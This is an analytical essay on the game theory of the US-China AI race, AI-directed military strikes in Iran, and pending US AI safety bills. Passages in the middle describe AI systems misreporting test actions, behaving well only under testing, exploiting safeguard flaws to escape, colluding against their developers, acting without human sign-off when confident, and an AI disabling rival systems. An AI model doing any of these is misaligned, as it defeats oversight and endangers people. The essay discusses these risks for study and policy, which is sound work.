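AI targeting was used on a very large scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a system from the American company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate does not rule out human review. Fourteen officers on duty around the clock could have spent 20 minutes on each target, but a small staff would have had little time for each.

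One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November, so AI's role is still in dispute. Maven reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this one.

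If Amodei is right that a person made the final decision to attack the school, a rule that a human must always be involved would not have prevented the attack. What that person knew, and how long they had to question it, probably mattered more.

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, cited the war's AI-directed strikes as proof that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, The Straits Times reported. In the United States, a presidential memorandum gives defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise how they buy AI so that they can quickly adopt models from several suppliers, according to researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's demands earlier in the year, but such a refusal has less effect if the Pentagon can switch to another company's model.

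### Talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. The talks are held under a convention on inhumane weapons and require consensus, so any military power can block a treaty. A group of government experts has worked on a text that would ban autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully and regulate the rest. The group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. In 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia among the three. Such votes show that most countries want rules, but do not bind the few that build the most advanced weapons.

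Definitions are a large part of the difficulty. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. One criterion was that the weapon be impossible to switch off once started. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has urged the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

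The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November has the same weakness. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", but nobody has defined "major". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua as reporting only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. Even so, the understanding goes further than the one on nuclear weapons in 2024, and Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect it. That is plausible, because such a general statement does not require either army to give up anything it has now.

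### How a military race differs from a commercial one

A company has to show its AI to sell it, so rivals can try a new model within hours of its release and judge how far ahead it is. An army gains from surprise, so the first proof of what its systems can do may come in a war. Pacing can fail in Fudenberg and Koh's model if cheating stays hidden for too long. The Soviet Union hid the size of its biological weapons programme for about 15 years.

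States also have more to lose than AI developers, since a country that comes second may lose a war, while a developer that comes second can still make money. A court or regulator can hold rival developers to the same rules, but no authority above states can enforce a bargain between them. In Armstrong's terms, enmity is much higher between armies than between companies, and higher enmity makes people accept more danger to win. Armies do have one reason to be cautious whatever their rivals do. Commanders want weapons that obey orders, and have little use for one that might attack its own side.

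Compliance would also be harder to check. A drone that needs a human's permission to fire can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could remove that requirement overnight. An inspector would have to read the code and be sure that nobody would replace it after the visit. The data centres that train the most capable models are at least large enough to find. But companies and armies now use the same models, so a government that agreed to slow their training would also slow its own military.

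## Whether game theory still applies when AI outthinks its designers

In the models and cases described so far, people compete to build AI. If they succeed, they may create something that makes its own plans and plans better than they do. One objection is that game theory is incomplete here, because it omits something that would change its conclusions. A stronger objection is that it is inapplicable, because nobody can write down a game that includes a mind far more capable than their own.

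The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge came close to the stronger claim in *Technological Singularity* (1993), which described the arrival of superhuman intelligence as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He was not writing about game theory, though, and he used a familiar argument about competition to explain why nobody would prevent that arrival. Every advance in automation is so useful, he wrote, that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. The two views are compatible because he expected the old models to fail once superintelligence arrived, and people still make the decisions in the race towards it.

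Some papers make the more modest claim that game theory is incomplete. *AI Plays?* (2025), which generalises the idea of equilibrium, argues that games between people and AI systems will urgently need a broader theory, and asks what an AI's payoffs would be. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) suggests that the usual concept of equilibrium may matter less for AI agents that can read each other's code. Neither paper is about the race between companies or states. Roussel and colleagues, who do model that race, concede that any game leaves out important things, but they propose improving their model rather than abandoning it. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more confident, arguing in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

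### Limits that have nothing to do with superintelligence

Roussel and colleagues point out that a state's ruling party is also playing a game at home, to stay in power. A leader can therefore face a prisoner's dilemma when the country faces a stag hunt. Suppose again that winning is worth 1, disaster costs 9 and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. A country that builds superintelligence alone then expects to lose 1. But a leader who counts only a third of the loss from disaster, because most disasters would happen after they expect to leave office, expects to gain 0.2.

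The payoffs are also guesses, because nobody has measured how bad disaster would be compared with how good winning would be. A different guess can move the threshold for a stag hunt from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Companies may not reason this way either. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that they tend not to act on ambiguous evidence that they have to interpret with game theory.

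Describing AI development as a race for strategic advantage can help to start one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that this description could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it encourages developers to cut corners and makes rivals more suspicious of each other. The stag-hunt models suggest how suspicion could start a race. At a 20 per cent chance of disaster, a player should pause if it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will. If talk of a race lowers its confidence from 50 to 40 per cent, it does better to build, and its rival then has a reason to build too.

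Models of trade and war have the same weaknesses, and theorists deal with them by adding players, rounds and beliefs. These weaknesses are good reasons to distrust the exact numbers any one model produces.

### Moves that nobody listed

A game-theoretic model starts with a list of what each player can do. In the two-player models of the race, the list is only "build or pause" and includes nothing the AI itself might do. A superintelligent system could do things nobody has thought of, so nobody could list them in advance.

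In 1972, the economist G. L. S. Shackle similarly objected that game theory removes surprise from war, because it assumes that each player knows everything that can happen, "like a chess player of super-human intellectual range" (quoted in Schipper, 2021, *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*).

Theorists can now model players who do not know all the moves. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) begins with a game between two players, whom we can call Ann and Bob. Ann can stop, in which case each gets 1, or continue. If she continues, Bob can choose a move that gives her 2 and himself 3, or one that gives her 0 and himself 2. Bob would choose the first, so Ann should continue. But if she has never thought of that move, she expects to get 0 by continuing, so she stops. She also stops if she knows about the move but thinks it more likely than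 not that Bob doesn't.

Both players lose because of what Ann does not know, so a move that nobody listed can be an opportunity as well as a threat. In an AI race, such a move might be a weapon or a way to inspect a rival's data centres without learning its secrets.

The usual idea of equilibrium does not fit this game, because Ann cannot plan a reply to a move she cannot imagine. Halpern and Rêgo instead describe the game separately from each player's point of view. In their version of equilibrium, each player does as well as possible in the game it believes it is playing. Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game described this way has at least one such equilibrium.

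A player may also suspect that there are moves it cannot name. Halpern and Rêgo represent this suspicion as a "virtual move", whose payoff the player has to guess. Chess programs similarly look a certain number of moves ahead and then score the position without playing the game out. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that a country might make peace overtures if it suspected that its enemy had a technology it could not conceive of, and that a player might delay a decision in the hope of discovering more moves. Both responses would favour restraint in an AI race. But the same suspicion could make a country hurry to build a weapon of its own.

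Being unaware of a danger is different from considering it impossible. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) shows this with an official who must choose between two policies and an expert who knows which one is right. Both lose 1 if the official chooses wrongly, and the expert loses another 10 by giving false advice. Suppose the official can imagine circumstances in which the second policy would be right, but is certain they don't exist. If the expert recommends the second policy, the official concludes that they do exist, since the expert would not lose 10 just to lie, and takes the advice.

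An official who cannot imagine those circumstances ignores the advice, either deciding that the expert is being irrational or inventing a false explanation, such as that the expert's interests are opposed to the official's own. Critics who dismiss AI companies' warnings as marketing may have good grounds, but a listener who could not imagine the danger would dismiss true warnings in the same way.

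Schipper's own example is about delegation. A manager can do a job herself or give it to an agent. She knows of two ways he could do it, and delegating is better for her whichever of the two he chooses. But the agent has a third option, which gives him 10 and her nothing, and he takes it. Next time she does the job herself. Schipper calls such games "self-destroying" because playing them rationally changes what the players know about them. He proves that players who keep making discoveries can reach a game that no longer surprises them, though they may still understand it differently.

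That is some comfort to a company that delegates work to AI if the first surprise is a deleted file, but not if it is a disaster that leaves nobody to play again.

Surprises can also disrupt agreements. Heifetz and colleagues avoid using equilibrium because they doubt that players whose view of the game has just changed would already have agreed on how to play the rest of it. The 1972 missile freeze had a milder version of this problem when both sides began fitting several warheads to each missile. A pause in AI development might need a rule for revising it whenever someone discovers that a new technique gets around it.

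Game theory can account for surprise, so Shackle's complaint is out of date. But Halpern and Rêgo's framework assumes a modeller who knows every possible move, and nobody could know every move available to a superintelligence. A government could add a virtual move called "something we have not thought of" to its analysis, but it would still have to guess how likely the AI was to have such a move and what would happen next. Game theory cannot improve those guesses, so this part of the incompleteness objection still holds.

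### A danger that can respond

Most race models treat disaster as a chance event that occurs either with a fixed probability or, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, at a rate that depends on how far capability exceeds safety. They leave out the possibility that an AI might look for the weakest point in its safeguards.

Suppose a data centre has ten flaws, each with a 2 per cent chance of letting an AI system escape by accident. The chance that the system escapes is 18 per cent, and it falls to 2 per cent if the developer repairs nine of the flaws. But a system that is trying to escape, and is good at finding flaws, will look for the tenth, so the nine repairs may do very little to stop it.

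A system that can choose its actions could also affect the race. It might behave well only while its developers are testing it, or persuade them that a rival is about to win. OpenAI's cancelled model GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done in tests. This is much less serious than manipulating a race, but it means a developer's estimate of the danger may depend on reports from the system it is assessing.

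A single probability can still fairly summarize what an AI system might choose to do. Insurers, for example, estimate the probability of a burglary even though burglars choose which houses to rob. A single probability fails as a summary when it changes with the players' own choices, because the race may then be a different game.

The columnist Andreas Kluth thinks the game of chicken describes the AI race better than the prisoner's dilemma. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, he borrows an image from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither would start a fire on purpose, but either could start one through provocation or a mistake.

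Kluth would be right if most of the danger came from haste. Suppose that one developer building alone and unhurried has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, while two racing developers have a combined 40 per cent chance. If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −9, building alone is worth 0.5, compared with 0 for a mutual pause. Racing a rival is worth −3.6, while letting the rival build alone is worth −1.4. Each developer wants the other to give way, but would give way itself if it were sure that the other would not. If racing also carried only a 5 per cent chance of disaster, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

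### Expecting a better player to win

*Vingean uncertainty*, a page on LessWrong, quotes Vinge's account of trying to write a story about a superhuman mind. The editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

The page explains the difficulty with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves exactly, but they knew it would try to win, and they could predict the result of a game much better than they could predict the moves.

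Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer, having no idea which it will choose, gives each a 5 per cent chance. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks one of the 20 at random. The observer makes the same forecast of the next move for both machines, but very different forecasts of who will win. An odd move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue made it, but if Deep Blue made it, the observer has probably missed its purpose.

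People can therefore have some idea of the outcome without knowing how a superintelligence would act. If its aims conflicted with theirs, they should expect to lose, perhaps in a way none of them had imagined. This partly answers the objection about unlisted moves, because the race models require only the outcome and its probability.

Greater intelligence may give a player no advantage in a simple, closed game. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. But every computer is part of a much more complicated world, he adds, so a machine playing the game might get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. He compares people facing a superintelligence to people of the eleventh century looking at a drawing of an air conditioner, who would not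 recognise it as a way to cool a house because they would not know the physics that makes it work.

A rule that forbids an AI system from doing certain dangerous things covers only the dangers that the rule's writers thought of. A limit on how capable the system may become also protects against dangers they didn't foresee, so people can see why it would be useful without knowing how the system would defeat them.

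How dangerous a system is depends on its goals as well as its ability. Deep Blue's programmers knew it was trying to win at chess, but the developers of a superintelligence might not know what it was trying to do. *Vingean uncertainty* suggests that they could still make some guesses, because certain means, such as a supply of energy, are useful for almost any goal. But two people could agree that a superintelligence would win any contest with humanity and still disagree about whether there would be one. Most disagreement about the probability of disaster is of this kind, and reasoning about chess does not resolve it.

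### Programs that can read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a prisoner's dilemma, played once, in which each player writes a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. One such program, usually called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, they both cooperate. If one of them switches to a program that defects, the other's CliqueBot defects too, and the player who switched ends up worse off.

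Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains that it is an ordinary equilibrium in a larger game, in which the players choose programs instead of choosing to cooperate or defect. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of that game, according to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Readable code therefore changes the prisoner's dilemma in roughly the same way as a high chance of disaster. It makes cooperation possible, but each player still has to expect the other to cooperate.

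CliqueBot is too fragile for practical use, because adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that use mathematical logic to reason about what their opponent will do. They can cooperate with programs whose code differs from theirs, and never cooperate with one that defects.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes a simpler method. A program cooperates unconditionally with some small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but after about 20 steps on average one of them cooperates unconditionally, and all the earlier ones copy it. A program that always defects can exploit this method only 5 per cent of the time. With three players, the simplest version may never finish,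 because each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average.

Unlike a company or government, an AI system has code that a rival could read, but its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can fully interpret. The rival could run a copy to see what it does, but would need to be sure that the copy matched the system actually in use. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs for games in which the programs can read each other's code, and found deceptive strategies as well as cooperative ones.

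Cooperation between AI systems might not help their owners, either. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police are worse off when the prisoners cooperate with each other. Two rival companies' systems might use their knowledge of each other to keep to an agreed pace of development, or to help each other escape the companies' control.

Program equilibrium shows that the standard prediction that players will defect depends on neither player being able to see how the other will decide. It doesn't show that game theory is inapplicable, because game theorists discovered it by constructing a larger game.

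### The AI as a player

If the problem is that the AI makes choices, a theorist can add it to the game as a player. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a robot and a person who can switch it off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide.

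Suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the person. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 5 on average, because the person will allow a good plan and stop a bad one. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone because it is uncertain about the plan's value.

The robot's reason to let the person decide weakens as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9.84 and letting the person decide is worth 9.90. If the person makes the wrong decision 2 per cent of the time, the value of letting them decide falls to about 9.70, and the robot does better to act. A system that outthinks people might often be confident in its plans, and often right that people make mistakes. It might also have different goals from theirs,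 in which case the argument does not apply.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein drop the assumption that the AI wants what people want. In their 2024 paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, humanity and an AGI can each attack the other or leave it alone. Each gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack.

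Salib and Goldstein propose to change the payoffs by letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that people and AIs both gain from trade. If trade raised each side's payoff from peace to 6,000, neither would want to attack a peaceful partner, and the game would become a stag hunt. But they limit the argument to an AGI that people still have some chance of defeating. A superintelligence that could secure a payoff of 5,000 whatever people did would have no reason to fear them, and it might not need to trade with them either.

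Other models avoid listing the AI's moves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the first powerful AI system could permanently disable the second. In their simplest model, it can if

attack time < lag time + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second system is behind. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 20 and the second system is 15 days behind, the first system wins. If the second is only five days behind, it can defend itself in time. The model does not require anyone to know what the attack would be. It also shows that the time a system takes to become dangerous is irrelevant if it is the same for both.

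This matters for the race between developers because many models of that race assume that the first superintelligence can stop all later ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which the lag is probably months, attack and defence take days, and the chance that a single system ends up in control is at least 92 per cent. They acknowledge that nobody knows the true values. Estimating attack time means estimating how long it would take to do something that people may not be able to imagine, and giving it a number does not remove that ignorance.

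Adding the AI as a player answers the complaint that race models treat it as part of the environment, but it raises the question in *AI Plays?* of what the AI's payoffs are. The payoffs in these games are assumptions. Making such assumptions is reasonable for a system that people can study and whose plans they can still obstruct, but much less so for a superintelligence.

The race to build AI is easier to model than the behaviour of an AI that outthinks its designers, because what a government does depends on what it believes. If a government thinks the chance of disaster is 5 per cent, an analyst can use a model to work out its rational choice even if the true chance is 40 per cent. But the model won't show that the government's belief is wrong. The race becomes harder to model separately from the AI's behaviour as AI systems do more of the research and advise more of the people in charge,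 since a capable system could then influence what those people believe.

### A chance of disaster between 2 and 40 per cent

Suppose a government cannot say how likely disaster is, only that the chance lies somewhere between 2 and 40 per cent. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold for a stag hunt in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* is 10 per cent. The government does not know which game it is playing:

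| Outcome for one player | 2% chance of disaster | 40% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Build alone | 0.8 | −3.0 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −0.18 | −3.6 |
| Pause alone | −1.16 | −4.2 |

The government could decide by averaging the payoffs. Each payoff in this model changes in proportion to the chance of disaster, so only the average chance matters. If every chance between 2 and 40 per cent is equally likely, the average is 21 per cent. The government should then treat the race as a stag hunt and pause if it is at least 42 per cent sure that its rival will pause.

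But a government with no idea of the true figure might instead think it as likely to lie between 2 and 4 per cent as between 4 and 8 or between 20 and 40. The average is then about 12.7 per cent, so the race is still a stag hunt on average, even though the true figure is slightly more likely to be below 10 per cent than above it. The government now needs to be 76 per cent sure, however, that its rival will pause.

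If the government thinks only the two extremes are possible, the average exceeds 10 per cent once it gives the higher one more than about a 21 per cent chance. So a serious minority opinion that AI is very dangerous can be enough to change the game.

The government could also prepare for the worst. If it assumes the worst about the danger but not about its rival, it should treat the chance of disaster as 40 per cent, and pause if it thinks the rival is at least 17 per cent likely to pause. If it assumes the worst about the rival too, it expects the rival to build. Building is then worth −3.6 and pausing −4.2, so the government should build, even though worst-case reasoning can sound like an argument for caution.

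That result reverses if the loser's AI is just as dangerous, as in the "Harmony" game. If the rival builds, building is then worth −5.76 and pausing is worth −4.2, so a player guarding against the worst case would pause.

A third rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. In the original model, the maximum regret from building is 3, which occurs if the rival pauses and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. The maximum regret from pausing is 0.98, which occurs if the rival builds and the chance is 2 per cent. Under this rule, a government should pause.

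Ignorance alone therefore favours neither restraint nor racing. The better choice depends on the decision rule, what the government expects of its rival, and whether a second AI adds to the danger. Martin and Kelly may well be right that restraint is rational for each state, but in this model that holds only if the state judges the average danger to be above the threshold and has some confidence in its rival.

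The case for restraint is stronger if the countries could learn more by waiting. Suppose the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 2 or 40 per cent, and a year of research would show both countries which it is. If both build now, each has an expected payoff of −1.89. If both wait, they will race if the chance turns out to be 2 per cent and can keep pausing if it is 40 per cent, which raises each country's expected payoff to about −0.09. Almost all the benefit comes from not racing when the chance of disaster is 40 per cent.

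This requires both countries to wait, and to trust each other enough to keep waiting if the news is bad. It also requires research that can narrow the range without building the system. If Amodei is right that researchers need fairly strong models to study, they might learn little from a very early pause. They could learn more by pausing just before a dangerous threshold, if somebody can tell where it is.

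## Proposed remedies: company agreements and national law

Pausing just before a dangerous threshold requires someone to recognize that it is near. The models closest to it are usually unreleased, so only people with access to a company's internal work can judge how close the threshold is.

### Evaluators inside the companies

As a first step, Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators such as METR nearly the same access as employees. They would watch training as it happens, check that the company follows its own safety rules and report incidents. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that Amodei compared this to banking, where federal supervisors work inside large banks and can see their data. This remedy is the easiest to start because a company can admit evaluators without an agreement with its rivals. Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its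 Hands* that the law should require independent monitors in every AI company. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that both want to pace their development may still race if each can hide its progress from the other. An evaluator solves that problem only if rivals learn what it finds, so an auditor who reports only to a company's own board does little to slow a race.

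Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They warn, according to Common Dreams, that inspections could let companies continue dangerous work with a stamp of approval. This is a good reason not to treat an evaluator's report as proof of safety. But an evaluator can check whether a company is keeping to a set pace without predicting what a model will do, by establishing how much computing power the company is using or whether a new model is already helping to build the next one.

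### A legal wait before a model helps build its successor

Amodei also wants Congress to slow recursive self-improvement by making developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable. Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* says the aim is to keep self-improvement from accelerating out of control. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

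Suppose a developer could use each generation of AI to help build the next, cutting development time to 30 days. Without a wait, it could go through about 12 generations a year. A 60-day wait would reduce that to four, and a 90-day wait to three.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, considers these waits too short and thinks progress could still accelerate dramatically. His concern is reasonable, because the rule would limit the number of generations but not how much each one improves. The agency could partly address this by extending the wait, if it acts in time. Enforcement would also be difficult. A developer could call a new model a minor update or use it only for internal research, out of customers' sight, so the law would need evaluators inside the company.

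A wait that bound only American developers could also help China. Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If each wait delayed American labs by the full 90 days, two to four of them would use up that lead. The actual delay would be shorter, because people and older models could keep working. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as chip controls, so it can take reasonable precautions.

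### Capability thresholds tied to safeguards

A rule could instead make a developer's speed depend on its safety work. For example, if a model could break into software by itself, its developer would have to pass certain safety tests before going further. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls company promises like this "if-then commitments".

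*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) would extend the idea to the whole field. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too, and all of them resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds. This makes testing less risky for a developer, which would fall behind its rivals if it found a danger and paused alone. But a developer with a launch date to meet would still have a reason not to test thoroughly, so someone else should run the tests.

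The thresholds that companies have set are often vague. Karnofsky defends this on the grounds that waiting for a mature science of AI risk could take decades. He compares the commitments to the first version of a product and suggests judging companies partly by how often they revise them. That was reasonable in 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since revised their policies to allow themselves more freedom if a rival goes ahead. Judging companies by their revisions therefore requires checking whether the revisions tighten or loosen the policies. A law would stop companies from loosening their own thresholds, but Congress would be slower than the companies to correct a bad one.

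### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed none of these remedies by early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues compare three broad bills, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for the evaluation of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave states free to pass stricter laws. Two other pending bills are narrower or more drastic.

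| Bill | Stage | Main effect on the competition |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; revised outline in November | Independent evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Government approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, limits on pace, and liability |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee since July | Power to order a slowdown or shutdown |
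| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating the race itself. It would let the government require companies to state and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into building them. The government could also require human oversight, which would effectively ban full recursive self-improvement. The sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, promise emergency powers and civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

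The bill's emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but most of its other provisions would take effect after 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, the limits on pace would probably not apply until July 2028. Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet covers a period ending ten months earlier.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a different gap, in its coverage of testing and unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. But the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. It might not have applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face,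 because they did so during a test, using a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that incident.

### A ban on superintelligence

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would change the payoffs most. A person who built superintelligence could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. In the sponsors' announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar says the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans.

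The scope of the ban would depend on how the law defined superintelligence. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, a description that could fit some models already on sale. The announcement of the finished bill refers instead to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

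The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill. Supporters of a ban have a strong case if no one would learn how to control superintelligence in an extra year or two, because slowing development would then only postpone the disaster. Amodei replies that AI can be built safely and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

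A national ban cannot bind Chinese developers, and a player's worst outcome in the LessWrong model is to pause alone. The bill therefore directs the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls. An American ban would make a US treaty offer more believable but leave the country with less to give in return.

### What Congress could pass

Democrats will control both houses of Congress in January, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If President Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Public opinion favours them, since 64 per cent of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*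 (2026). But AP found no consensus on which ideas should go into a final law.

### Who would write the rules

Brivael Le Pogam, the startup founder who suspects large labs of wanting to keep out competitors, also objects that Amodei discusses how to align AI at length but never how to align the officials who would control it. Competing regulators, courts and elections offer some protection, but officials will depend on the largest companies for much of their technical knowledge.

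According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would apply only to companies that make very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Small newcomers would be exempt, so the rules would not directly keep them out of the market.

The draft would mainly have protected Anthropic from the government. Officials could block a model only if they could foresee a near-term danger of it doing over $1 billion in damage or causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model, and the law would override some state rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says this is the only federal bill that Anthropic has supported, and predicts that the company will keep opposing strong bills. Amodei has since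 promised to make stronger legislation a top priority, with states largely free to go further. Whether Anthropic supports the SAFE AI Act will be a good test of that promise.

Another proposal would let politicians decide who may compete. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan under which Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve smaller ones. Fewer competitors could make the race safer, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. However, established companies would have a strong reason to lobby against charters for new competitors. Jayapal's plan would restrict established companies too, by forbidding any company to own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on.

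### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

AI companies could try to slow development without waiting for Congress, but an agreement to do so may break antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake less bread, customers pay more for it, even if the bakers never discuss prices. An agreement among AI companies to delay better models could also count as restricting output, because customers would get weaker models for their money.

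Courts judge such agreements in one of two ways. If an agreement does nothing except restrict competition, it is illegal "per se", and the court does not consider its actual effects. If it is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save a pacing agreement that a court treats as illegal per se. An agreement to fund safety research together, while each company sets its own timetable, would have a much better chance of being found legal.

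Courts may give safety little weight even under the rule of reason. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court replied that competitors cannot defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason officials may not be able to weigh safety against lost competition.

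On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the coordination began with the July employee statement and that the companies agreed to slow down when, on 12 September, Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down for safety on its own, but they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

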